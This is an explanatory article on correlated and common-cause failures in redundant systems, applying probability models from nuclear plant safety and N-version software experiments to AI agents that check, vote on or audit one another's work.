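# Correlated failures and joint tail risk in AI systems with several components

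## What it means for components to fail together

Correlated failure is the tendency of several parts of a system to fail on the same occasions. It matters wherever people rely on a spare part, a second opinion or a vote, since each of these helps only when one part fails and another does not. Joint tail risk is the extreme case, the chance that many parts fail at once even though each seldom fails. Nuclear engineers encountered correlated failure in backup equipment, and banks in loan portfolios, before it became a concern in AI. Developers of AI systems now face it because they increasingly combine several language models (programs trained on very large bodies of writing to generate text), partly so that one can catch another's mistakes.

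An agent is a language model with added software that lets it use tools and carry out tasks with little supervision. Suppose one agent writes replies to customers who want refunds, and another reviews each reply before it goes out. The writer misapplies the refund policy in 1 case out of 100, and the reviewer also misjudges 1 case out of 100. A wrong reply reaches the customer only if both go wrong on the same case. This happens in 1 case out of 10,000 if their errors are independent, and more often if they tend to go wrong on the same cases.

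That multiplication is right only if the reviewer's mistakes coincide with the writer's no more often than they would by chance. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this: the reviewer is very often the same model as the writer with a different prompt (the written instructions a model works from), and two copies of one model have the same blind spots.

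### Series systems, redundant systems and votes

The writer and the reviewer are components, meaning parts whose success or failure can be scored separately. A component's marginal failure rate is how often it fails, regardless of whether the others fail. A joint failure occurs when two or more named components fail on the same task. If the components fail independently, the probability of a joint failure is the product of their marginal rates, called the independence product. In car safety, the glossary of Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* defines dependent failures as those whose probability of occurring together is not the product of their separate probabilities.

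The effect of a joint failure on a system depends on how its components are connected. A series system works only if every component works. For example, if one agent finds the figures for a report and another turns them into prose, the two form a series system, because an error by either spoils the report. Bhattacharjee, Nanda and Patra (2024), in *Errors due to departure from independence in multivariate Weibull distributions*, observe that analysts of series systems mostly assume independent components, although the lifetimes of real components depend heavily on one another.

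A redundant system works if at least one component, or some set number of them, works. The refund writer and its reviewer are redundant because one correct judgement is enough to stop a bad reply (assuming the reviewer's objection overrides the writer). In a two-out-of-three vote, three agents answer the same question and the system takes the answer that at least two of them give.

### How correlation changes the sum

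Let F₁ equal 1 if the first component fails on a task drawn at random and 0 if it works, and let F₂ do the same for the second. The average of F₁ is the marginal failure rate p₁, and the average of F₂ is p₂. The product F₁F₂ equals 1 only when both fail, so its average is the probability of a joint failure. Covariance is the average of (F₁ − p₁)(F₂ − p₂), which multiplies out to the average of F₁F₂ minus p₁p₂. Rearranged, this gives

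P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + Cov(F₁, F₂).

Nothing here is an approximation. The covariance is the whole of the error that someone makes by multiplying. It is hard to read on its own, however, because its possible size depends on the failure rates, so statisticians usually rescale it into a correlation. For two variables that take only the values 0 and 1, this correlation has its own name, phi:

φ = Cov(F₁, F₂) / √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)].

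For the refund agents, p₁ and p₂ are both 0.01, so the denominator is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. Suppose φ is 0.3, which most people would call a modest correlation. The covariance is then 0.3 × 0.0099 = 0.00297, and the probability that both fail is 0.0001 + 0.00297 = 0.00307. This is about 0.31%, roughly 31 times the 0.01% expected under independence. When the writer errs, the reviewer misses the error about 31% of the time, although it misjudges only 1% of cases overall. Bhardwaj and colleagues report values of φ between 0.58 and 0.92 for agents, so 0.3 is not a pessimistic choice, although nobody has yet replicated their experiments.

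Phi is harder to interpret when the two failure rates differ. If one component fails 1% of the time and the other 10%, they can fail together at most 1% of the time, so φ cannot exceed about 0.30. With a φ of 0.3, the refund reviewer still caught more than two thirds of the writer's errors, but here the same value would mean that the weaker component fails on practically every task where the better one fails. An engineer therefore can't judge much about the remaining protection from a correlation without also knowing each component's failure rate.

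Positive dependence is not bad for every system. If we count successes instead of failures, both deviations from the average change sign and their product stays the same, so the covariance does too:

P(both work) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + Cov(F₁, F₂).

If two components in series each fail on 1% of tasks, both work on 98.01% of tasks when their failures are independent and on about 98.31% when the correlation φ is 0.3, so correlation makes the series system more reliable. If the same components form a redundant pair, which fails only when both do, that correlation makes the pair fail 31 times as often as it would under independence. Each component still fails equally often, but more of the failures fall on the same tasks, so more tasks have no failures and more have two. Multiplying the individual probabilities therefore underestimates the reliability of a chain of two agents and overestimates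 that of an agent checked by a reviewer.

With three or more components, correlations between pairs don't determine whether a series system is more or less reliable than the independence product. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that the gap between the system's true reliability and that product is a sum of terms, each involving the covariance between one component's success and the joint success of all those after it. Those terms can be negative even when every pair is positively correlated. For example, if three components each succeed on half of tasks, every pair could succeed together on 26% of tasks, slightly above the 25% expected under independence, while all three succeed together on only 2%, compared with an independence product of 12.5%.

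The same problem applies to a two-out-of-three vote. If three agents each fail 1% of the time independently, at least two fail together on about 0.03% of tasks. If φ is 0.3 for every pair, the figure is between 0.31% and 0.92%, depending on how often all three fail at once, which the pairwise correlations don't determine. To get a single number, an analyst needs either a measurement of triple failures or a model of the dependence. One family of such models uses copulas, functions that join separate distributions into a joint one, which became notorious through their use in credit markets.

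Dependence raises a vote's failure rate most, in relative terms, when each agent rarely fails. Bhardwaj and colleagues calculate the failure rate of the same vote for agents that succeed on only 61% of tasks. The rate is 33.8% if the agents fail independently and about 37% under one joint distribution that fits the pairwise association they measured, a relative increase of about a tenth. They present the 37% as an illustration rather than a bound, for the reason just given. Voting helps such unreliable agents only a little even when they are independent, so dependence has less benefit to remove. If each agent fails more than half the time, dependence helps. When three agents each fail on 60% of tasks, the vote fails on 64.8% if they are independent but on 60% if they always fail on the same tasks.

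### What holds whatever the dependence

Suppose an engineer knows the marginal rates and refuses to assume anything else. The Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds give the full range of what remains possible. For m components with success rates s₁ to sₘ,

max(0, s₁ + … + sₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all work) ≤ the smallest of the s values.

The upper limit holds because a chain cannot work more often than its least reliable component. The lower limit is the worst case, in which no two components fail on the same task, so each failure spoils a different task. Both limits are attainable, so tightening them requires further information.

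If four components each succeed on 75% of tasks, the lower bound on the chance that all four succeed is 4 × 0.75 − 3 = 0. This happens when each component fails on a different quarter of the tasks, so that every task has one failure. The chance would be about 31.6% if the failures were independent and 75% if the components always failed together. For m components, the lower bound is zero whenever the average success rate is at or below 1 − 1/m, so a chain of ten agents that each succeed 90% of the time could fail on every task.

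The same inequality applies to failures, and very reliable components behave quite differently when they are in series than when they are redundant. The table shows the chance that the whole system fails when each component fails 1% of the time.

| System | Independent failures | φ = 0.3 between each pair | Any dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two in series | 1.99% | 1.69% | 1% to 2% |
| Redundant pair | 0.01% | 0.31% | 0% to 1% |
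| Two-out-of-three vote | 0.03% | 0.31% to 0.92% | 0% to 1.5% |

For the series system, assuming independence can understate the risk only slightly, because it gives a failure probability of 1.99% and the worst case is 2%. For the redundant pair, the worst case is a hundred times the probability under independence. That probability is almost at the bottom of the possible range, so assuming independence can overstate the risk only slightly. Measuring how often components succeed together narrows these ranges without a dependence model, as Bhardwaj and colleagues do for chains of agents.

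### How AI components come to share failures

Two agents can fail together even if neither influences the other, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose that on any given task the agents fail independently, each with a probability θ that depends on the task. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a theoretical paper on when multi-agent systems help, treats repeated calls to one model this way. Across tasks, the probability that both agents fail is the average of θ², which equals the square of the average of θ plus the variance of θ, so the covariance between their failures is that variance. If about 3.3% of refund cases are hard, and each agent fails on about 31% of those and never on the rest, the marginal failure rate is 1% and φ is 0.3, as in the worked example.

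Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) found something close to this pattern in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They asked 15 openly available models 529 estimation questions, collected 2.51 million answers, and measured each error in orders of magnitude. For a fixed question and run, the errors of two answers from the same model were practically uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.010 and +0.032 across models. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, and those of two answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591. Averaging thirty answers from one model cut the error by a median of only 1.7%, whereas it would have cut the error by 74 to 79% if the answers had been unbiased on each question. The models were small and ran with extended reasoning switched off, so the exact figures may not carry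 over to stronger systems. The correlations are between sizes of error, so they cannot be used in the formula for φ.

Fortuna and Bertalanič are cautious about the cause, because similar training text, features of the questions, or mistakes in the answer key would each produce the pattern. Their audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly mislabelled, but removing those changed the results little, so training text and question features remain possible explanations.

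The most direct source of a shared weakness is a shared base model, the trained network from which developers make more specialised versions. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call the result monoculture collapse. In their hypothetical example, a bank runs five fraud-detection agents, all fine-tuned from one base model, and fraudsters find a phrasing that the base model misclassifies. All five agents pass the transactions, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports that copies of one model observing the card game Hanabi also failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Reid and colleagues argue that using a different base model removes only part of the overlap, since developers draw on much of the same web text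 and use similar architectures and training methods.

Components can also fail together because they share a prompt, a tool, a provider or a specification. Agents that work from the same prompt are all exposed to whatever is misleading in it. Fortuna and Bertalanič found this incidentally, because some of their runs used different versions of the prompt. When they did not correct for the run, the leftover errors of teammates correlated at up to 0.65 in one model. A broken calculator tool will give every agent that calls it the same wrong total, and an outage at a provider stops every agent that runs on its servers. Errors caused by an ambiguous specification are harder to notice. If the policy allows refunds "within 30 days" and omits the starting date, a writer and a reviewer may both count from the order when the company meant delivery, and each will find the other's work correct.

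*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) calculates exactly, for artificial votes, how shared evidence affects majority error. Nine agents vote yes or no, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 1.96% of cases. If one case in ten comes with misleading evidence that makes each agent wrong 80% of the time, the majority's error rises to 11.57%. Part of this increase occurs because each agent's own error rate rises from 20% to 26%. Nine independent agents at 26% would produce a wrong majority about 5.7% of the time, so roughly half of the 11.57% comes from the errors occurring together. If the misleading evidence makes each agent wrong 90% of the time, 24% of unanimous verdicts are wrong, so a unanimous vote is poor grounds for skipping a check.

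Agreement is most misleading when components fail in the same way at the same time. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary of the international safety standard for car electronics, calls this a common mode failure. In its example, a system compares two temperature sensors and switches to a safe state if they differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors drift together, the comparison does not detect the error. Language models can also fail this way. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model.

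### Shared weakness and propagation

An error can also spread from one component to others. Reid and colleagues imagine a factory where a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as 105K. The purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent rearranges the factory and the logistics agent books trucks. All four agents produce bad output, but the last three might have done their jobs correctly with the right number. ISO distinguishes cascading failures like this, in which one element's failure causes another to fail, from common cause failures, in which two or more elements fail directly from a single event or root cause, such as a shared weakness. The two can overlap in practice, since an error passed along in a cascade may become a common cause, as when a search agent gives the same false document to both the writer and the reviewer.

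Agents can also spread errors by talking to each other. Reid and colleagues describe agents that adopt a confident agent's mistake and repeat it until the group appears certain, although none of them began with much confidence in the claim. This can happen among agents built on different models, and even in a vote if the agents can see one another's ballots.

A joint failure rate alone cannot separate these mechanisms. A better test is to give each component the task on its own, with correct inputs and no access to the others' output. Failures that still coincide point to a shared weakness or a task that is hard for every component, while those that disappear had spread from one component to another. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran a version of this test, with agents working side by side as well as in a handoff. The association persisted when the agents never saw each other's work, so propagation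 cannot be the whole explanation, though the researchers do not claim to know how much it added in the handoff.

The right repair depends on why the components failed together. Replacing the reviewer with a different model may reduce a weakness it shares with the writer. This helps much less when the writer's summary contains a false order date and the reviewer sees only that summary. In that case, the reviewer needs the original order record.

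## Common-cause failures in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers were quantifying shared weaknesses decades before language models began reviewing each other's work. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so a plant has spare pumps, valves and diesel generators to keep cooling it. If each of two pumps fails to start once in 1,000 demands (occasions when the plant needs it to work) and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million demands. Real pairs fail together more often, because a single cause, such as a flooded room or a bad maintenance procedure, can disable both pumps. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission says that when its inspectors find a deficiency at a plant, a greater potential for common-cause failure is often a substantial part of the risk that the deficiency creates.

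Engineers therefore stopped trying to calculate the probability of joint failure from the components' individual failure rates. They treat joint failure as a separate event with its own probability.

### The beta factor

The simplest model of this kind divides a component's failures into those that affect only that component and those that disable the whole redundant group. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of failures in the second category. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), a paper on systems whose components can fail simultaneously, credits the idea to Fleming and reports that it is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronics.

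If a component's marginal failure rate is p, common causes account for βp and the component's own troubles for (1 − β)p. A redundant pair fails if a common cause strikes or if both components happen to fail separately:

P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]².

For the pumps, p is 0.001. With a β of 5%, the first term is 0.00005 and the second is about 0.0000009. Both pumps fail about 5.1 times in 100,000 demands, roughly 51 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

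Adding a third identical pump barely helps. The second term becomes 0.00095³, which is less than one in a billion, but the first term doesn't change, so all three pumps still fail together 5.0 times in 100,000. If failures were independent, the third pump would make joint failure a thousand times rarer. Better pumps also help less than they would under independence. If each pump fails a tenth as often and β stays at 5%, the pair fails about a tenth as often, instead of a hundredth.

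When failures are rare, β nearly equals the correlation φ, so the pumps have a φ of about 0.05, which most people would dismiss as negligible.

### The common cause in a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram of how smaller failures combine to produce a large one. The event the engineer fears, such as the loss of cooling water, is at the top. An AND gate means that every event beneath it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. Two redundant pumps go under an AND gate because both must fail. To include a common cause, the analyst puts an OR gate under each pump, with one input for that pump failing on its own and another for a common cause that disables both.

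The second input, the common cause, has to be the same event under both pumps. If an analyst enters it as two separate events, the AND gate multiplies their probabilities and the calculated probability returns to one in a million. When it is entered as one event, the tree reduces to two ways of losing the water: both pumps fail independently, or the common cause occurs. In the example, the common cause accounts for 98% of the total probability of losing the water. The NRC raises the probability of the common-cause event when it evaluates a deficiency that could have affected every redundant component in a group.

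### Three or more components

The beta-factor model leaves out common causes that disable only two of three pumps. The multiple-Greek-letter model accounts for them with a second parameter, γ, which is the fraction of failures shared with at least one other component that are shared with at least two others. Groups of more than three components need additional parameters.

Suppose β is 5% and γ is 50% in a group of three pumps. In 100,000 demands, each pump fails 100 times, 5 of them together with at least one other pump. Half of those 5 failures involve all three pumps, and half involve only one other pump. If one working pump is enough, the system fails about 2.5 times, half as often as the beta-factor model predicts with the same β. If the plant needs two working pumps, the system fails about 6.5 times, somewhat more than the 5.3 the beta-factor model predicts.

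The alpha-factor model counts failure events instead of component failures, which makes its parameters easy to estimate. Each αₖ is the share of events in which exactly k members of the group fail. Suppose the records for groups of three pumps contain 100 events, of which 95 involve one pump, 3 involve two and 2 involve all three. The alpha factors are then 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. These events contain 95 + 6 + 6 = 107 pump failures, 12 of them shared, so β is about 11%, more than twice the 5% of events that had a common cause. Using a figure from one model in the other would therefore seriously misstate the risk.

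Marshall and Olkin published the general form in 1967. In their model, every possible set of components has its own source of shocks, which arrive at random at a constant rate, and a shock destroys every component in its set. Two pumps have three rates: λ₁ and λ₂ for shocks that hit one pump, and λ₁₂ for shocks that hit both. Then

P(pump 1 outlasts t₁ and pump 2 outlasts t₂) = exp[−λ₁t₁ − λ₂t₂ − λ₁₂ max(t₁, t₂)].

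The last term uses the later of the two times because a shared shock before then would keep at least one pump from reaching its time. The beta factor of pump 1 is λ₁₂/(λ₁ + λ₁₂), the fraction of shocks hitting it that are shared.

Ten components form 1,023 possible sets, far too many to estimate a separate failure rate for each. The multiple-Greek-letter and alpha-factor models need only ten rates because they assume that all sets of the same size have the same rate. The beta-factor model includes only shocks that hit one component or all of them, so it is a common-shock model.

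*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* compares several such simplifications after setting them all to the same pairwise beta factor. They then give the same results for every pair of components and differ only in how often larger groups fail together. The refund agents show how large that difference can be. Their failure rate of 1% and φ of 0.3 could come from a common shock that disables all the agents on about 0.3% of cases, or from the mix of hard and easy cases described earlier, in which the agents fail independently on any given case.

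| Failure | Common shock | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two agents | 0.31% | 0.31% |
| At least two of three | 0.32% | 0.73% |
| All three of three | 0.30% | 0.09% |
| All ten of ten | 0.30% | 0.00002% |

An engineer who had measured only how often pairs of agents fail together could not tell whether all ten agents would fail together once in 330 cases or once in 4 million.

### Estimates from pooled records

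Both pumps in the example fail together about once in 20,000 demands, so no single plant will have enough joint failures to estimate β. The NRC therefore has Idaho National Laboratory pool the records of US plants. The laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* draws on the event reports that plants file with the NRC and on two databases of equipment failures. The laboratory publishes the results as both alpha factors and multiple Greek letter parameters.

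*CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) uses events from 2006 to 2020. Earlier updates counted events from 1997, but the laboratory changed to a moving 15-year window so that the estimates would reflect recent performance. The 2020 update gives separate figures for different kinds of equipment and ways of failing, since a pump that won't start has a different history from one that stops while running.

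Pooling requires analysts to decide which components are alike. The NRC describes a common-cause group as a set of components, usually similar in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment, that have a high potential to fail from the same cause. It also acknowledges that modelling uncertainties can lead analysts to overestimate that potential.

Even national records can contain very few failures of a particular type of component. The first version of the 2020 update included plants with only one steam-driven auxiliary feedwater pump, although a common-cause failure requires at least two. When Ma and Kvarfordt removed these plants, five remained. Their records for 15 years showed no common-cause failures of these pumps and at most one independent failure. The estimates were therefore the same as, or close to, the prior, which is the general assumption the calculation starts from before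 it includes data on the component. Ma and Kvarfordt suggest that an analyst could instead use generic figures or those for other steam-driven pumps.

*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* gives generic beta factors of around 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment. It uses 5% as its realistic case, 20% for poorly separated components and 50% for a stressed system. An average over many plants can be misleading for a plant with unusually good or bad maintenance. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) examines a method intended to make risk models more accurate by accounting for the causes of failures.

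### How engineers reduce the shared part

The usual defences each remove something that redundant components share. Separation puts two redundant pumps in different rooms so that one fire or flood cannot reach both. Diversity uses different designs for the same job. For example, a plant can have one feedwater pump driven by an electric motor and another driven by steam, so that a loss of electricity stops only the first. If both pumps draw from the same water tank, the tank remains a common cause of failure.

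Staggered maintenance guards against repeated human error. A technician who services both pumps on the same morning can make the same mistake on each. If technicians service the pumps weeks apart and test the first before starting on the second, the test can reveal the mistake while the second pump still works.

### Shared software in digital control

Separation does little to protect against software defects. Plants are replacing older electrical control systems with digital ones, which may run the same program in several redundant channels. Even if the computers are in different rooms, every copy of the program has the same defect, and an input that triggers it in one channel will trigger it in any other channel that receives that input. For failures of this kind, β is close to 1. In *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues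 describe common-cause software failure as an obstacle to approving digital control and note that existing analyses mainly cover hardware. Separate teams can write different programs for the same function, but these programs also fail together, as the next section explains.

The NRC's 1993 policy on common-mode failures required an applicant to analyse each postulated failure for every event in the plant's accident analysis. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a diverse means of doing the job. Another part of the policy set out detailed design requirements, including hardwiring. According to the NRC's later account, the Commission approved these only as general guidance, and the regulator would judge case by case whether they were practical.

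This left little room for an applicant to argue that a particular failure was too unlikely to justify a second system. The NRC's staff asked the Commission to expand the acceptable use of risk information, according to Veil's *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*. The Commission agreed, and its decision, quoted in the NRC's *SRM-SECY-22-0076 Digital I&C Guidance Development* (2023), allows applicants to use risk-informed approaches to show that they have enough layers of protection.

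The ninth revision of the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) guides reviewers in applying the expanded policy. Applicants still have to assess their defence in depth and diversity. The NRC explained when it published the draft that this means identifying potential common-cause failures, addressing them, and assessing how any that have not been prevented would affect plant safety. An applicant who relies on a risk argument also needs some estimate of how often the shared software will fail, which records of pump failures don't provide.

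### Beta factors for AI agents

The arithmetic applies unchanged to AI agents, but it needs a value for β. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) derives one for AI systems that audit other AI systems. The paper treats an agent and its auditor as two redundant channels. Each thing they share has some probability of making both miss the same fault, and otherwise they miss faults independently.

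The estimate starts from a published finding that nine language models acting as judges, from seven model families, were worth about two independent votes. If every pair of n judges has the correlation φ, they are worth n/[1 + (n − 1)φ] independent votes, so nine judges are worth two when φ is about 0.44. For two components with the same failure rate p, the common-shock model gives

β = φ / [1 − p(1 − φ)].

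With an assumed miss rate of 10%, β is about 0.46, roughly nine times the nuclear engineers' realistic case. The miss rate has little effect on the result, since the formula gives 0.44 for a miss rate of 1% and 0.53 for 30%. A more important assumption is that common shocks cause all of the correlation, when hard cases could produce the same correlation. The preprint therefore treats β as an upper limit on how much an organisation could gain by removing what the auditor and the agent share.

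Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, put a beta factor into a model of a real system but assumed its value. Three language models read saved web pages about nine chemical substances and reported the official hazard statements, and a program kept each statement that a majority reported. Varying this common-cause share from zero to one barely changed the estimated range for the system's failure rate, from 3.6–6.2% to 3.6–7.2%.

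Common causes may still matter despite this result. The researchers defined the common-cause share as a fraction of the strongest model's failures, and that model never failed in 90 runs. Their formula leaves out any weakness shared only by the two weaker models, although a Marshall-Olkin model could include it as a shock to that pair. We cannot tell from the data whether such a weakness exists. If the two weaker models failed independently, we would expect both to fail in about three runs. There were no such runs, but one model's failures all came from a single substance and the other's from three. With so few substances, the lack of overlap could easily be due to chance.

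The program that combines the models' answers had a larger effect. Assuming that it fails on 5% of tasks raised the system's estimated failure rate to between 8.3% and 10.8%, even with no common cause among the models. In a fault tree, this program's failure is a single event that makes the system fail even if all three models answer correctly.

Neither preprint estimates β from a record of AI failures like the one for pumps. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest that later work could estimate it from how agents disagree on new tasks. A record of AI failures would be hard to keep because a developer may replace a language model within months, whereas a pump from 2006 is still a fair guide to a pump in 2020. The new version may have lost the old one's weaknesses and gained others, so past joint failures may be little help in predicting its failures. Two of the three models in the chemical study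 ran under names that did not specify a dated version, so repeating the experiment might test different systems.

AI developers can create demands more easily than nuclear engineers can. If two agents each fail on 1% of tasks and β is 0.46, they fail together about once in 215 tasks. A test of 2,000 tasks with known answers would show about nine joint failures, and the developer could repeat it for every new version. If the agents had the pumps' failure rate and β, it would take nearly 200,000 tasks to see ten joint failures. The test tasks also have to include whatever makes the agents fail together in use. If customers start sending refund requests in a format that confuses both agents, a test set from the previous year will give a β that is too low.

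## Program versions written separately, by people and by coding agents

An engineer can ask three teams to write a control system's program separately from one specification, to keep one software defect from disabling every channel. The system runs all three versions on every input and takes a two-out-of-three vote. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed this method, N-version programming, in 1978 as a software counterpart to redundant hardware.

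Engineers expected a large benefit because they assumed separate versions would fail independently. Under that assumption, if three versions each failed on one input in 1,000, a majority vote among them would fail on about three in a million. By the mid-1980s, some transport systems relied on pairs of programs. On the Airbus A310, the system that controlled the slats and flaps disconnected if the outputs of its two programs differed by more than a set threshold. Railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden, turned red when two programs disagreed. Some advocates thought voting would make careful testing of each version unnecessary, and one suggestion was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists.

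### The Knight-Leveson experiment

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program in Pascal without discussing it with each other. The program reads a set of radar points and checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then decides whether to launch an interceptor missile.

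The students received 15 worked examples for debugging, and each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set of tests for each program, because testing them all on the same set might have removed the same fault from all of them. They then ran every version on the same million random inputs and compared its 241 output values for each input with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. They counted a version as failing on an input if it crashed or got any of the values wrong.

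Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the worst failed 9,656 times. To test for independence, Knight and Leveson calculated how often two or more versions would fail on the same input by chance. If the versions have failure rates p₁ to p₂₇ and fail independently, the chance that none fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

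The chance that exactly one fails, P₁, is the sum of 27 similar products, and the chance that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the recorded failure rates, this chance is about 127 in a million. In the actual million tests, two or more versions failed on 1,255 inputs, about 100 standard deviations above the expected number, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence. On two of those inputs, eight of the 27 versions failed.

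Versions written by students at different universities also failed on the same inputs. Version 7, from Virginia, failed on only 71 of the million inputs, but versions 12 and 14, both from Irvine, failed on all 71 as well. A vote among these three versions would therefore fail at least as often as version 7 alone. If the failures had been independent, versions 7 and 12 would most likely never have failed on the same input.

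Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more versions. Programs with the same mistake did not always fail on the same inputs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. This caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, but only eight inputs made more than one version fail this way. Two other students overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a line. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in the other, and the first program also failed on all 37 inputs where the second did.

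### The dispute over the result

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, objected that the experiment was a classroom exercise and not proper N-version programming. In their view, the program was too small, the testing was inadequate, and a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to a study at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which programmers wrote six versions in six languages. Eighty-two faults were removed before the programs were accepted, and only one pair of them was identical.

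About five years after first presenting their results, Knight and Leveson responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They argued that counting identical faults is a poor way to measure joint failures, because many of the faults that made their own students' programs fail together looked unrelated and were sometimes in quite different parts of the code. They could find no evidence that the UCLA study had tested for independence. Its specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. The students' programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates.

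The best answer to the critics was that a second experiment reached the same result. According to Knight and Leveson, a team led by David Eckhardt of NASA, which included Kelly, collected 20 versions from four universities and also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently. The NASA study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, used a development method close to the one the critics recommended. Voting among three versions still reduced the average failure rate in both experiments, from 0.006 for a single version to 0.0002 in the NASA programs and from 0.0007 to 0.00004 in the students' programs.

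Knight and Leveson concluded only that the versions did not fail independently on their particular problem, and the critics offered no data against this conclusion. The critics could still be right that a stricter process makes joint failures rarer. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Cai and colleagues in which better training, stable specifications and cleaner procedures greatly reduced the number of joint failures.

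### Why separate versions fail together

A year before the Knight-Leveson paper appeared in a journal, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* why programmers who never communicate can write programs that fail on the same inputs. They imagined a large population of programmers who could write the program, and defined θ(x) as the proportion whose versions fail on input x. A version drawn at random fails on x with probability θ(x), and its overall failure rate is E[θ], the average of θ over all inputs.

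Two versions drawn separately fail independently on any given input, so both fail on x with probability θ(x)². The average over inputs then splits as it did for the refund agents:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The first term is the probability that both versions would fail if their failures were independent. The variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs in use is equally hard. If some of these inputs are harder than others, versions written by separate programmers will fail together more often than chance.

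Suppose 1% of inputs each cause half of all program versions to fail, and the rest cause no failures. The average failure rate is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so if two versions failed independently, the chance of both failing on the same input would be 0.005² = 0.000025. The actual chance is 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, which is 100 times as high. This ratio depends only on the proportion of hard inputs. If those inputs caused a fifth of all versions to fail instead of half, both probabilities would be lower but the ratio would still be 100.

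Eckhardt and Lee also derived the failure rate of a majority vote among N versions, where N is odd and m = (N + 1)/2 is the smallest majority:

P(vote fails) = E[ Σ (N choose k) θᵏ (1 − θ)ᴺ⁻ᵏ ], summed from k = m to N.

Under this formula, a vote is not always better than a single version. In the table, hard inputs stay at 1% of all inputs, while the share of versions that fail on them varies.

| Versions that fail on a hard input | One version fails | Vote of three fails | Vote of nine fails |
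|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20% | 0.10% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 60% | 0.60% | 0.65% | 0.73% |

A single version that fails on 0.5% of inputs looks reliable, and an engineer who assumed independent failures would expect a majority vote of three such versions to fail on fewer than one input in 10,000. In the middle row, the vote fails as often as a single version, because on every hard input it is as likely to be wrong as right. The benefit of voting depends on whether most versions get the hard inputs right, which a version's overall failure rate doesn't measure.

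These results are averages over all the versions that the population might produce, and a particular pair may do much better or worse, so it is difficult to show that a given system is reliable enough. To support a claim of at most one joint failure per million demands with 95% confidence, a direct test of the pair would need about three million demands without a joint failure. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) concludes that using several versions clearly improves reliability, but that researchers disagree about how much.

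### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both versions come from the same population of programmers. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let them come from two populations that use different methods. The chance of failure on input x is then θ_A(x) for a version written with method A and θ_B(x) for one written with method B, and

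P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two versions then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose each method has its own 1% of hard inputs, and half of the versions written with that method fail on each one. If the hard inputs are the same for both methods, the joint failure rate is 0.0025, as before. If the two sets overlap only by chance, one input in 10,000 is in both, and the joint failure rate is 0.0001 × 0.25 = 0.000025, the same as if the versions failed independently. If the sets don't overlap at all, the two versions never fail together.

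Mixing equally reliable methods has little downside. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes a positive covariance as more likely than a negative one, but adds that the Eckhardt-Lee result is the worst case. If θ has the same variance for both methods, their covariance can't exceed that variance, so a mixed pair is on average no worse than a pair written with one method.

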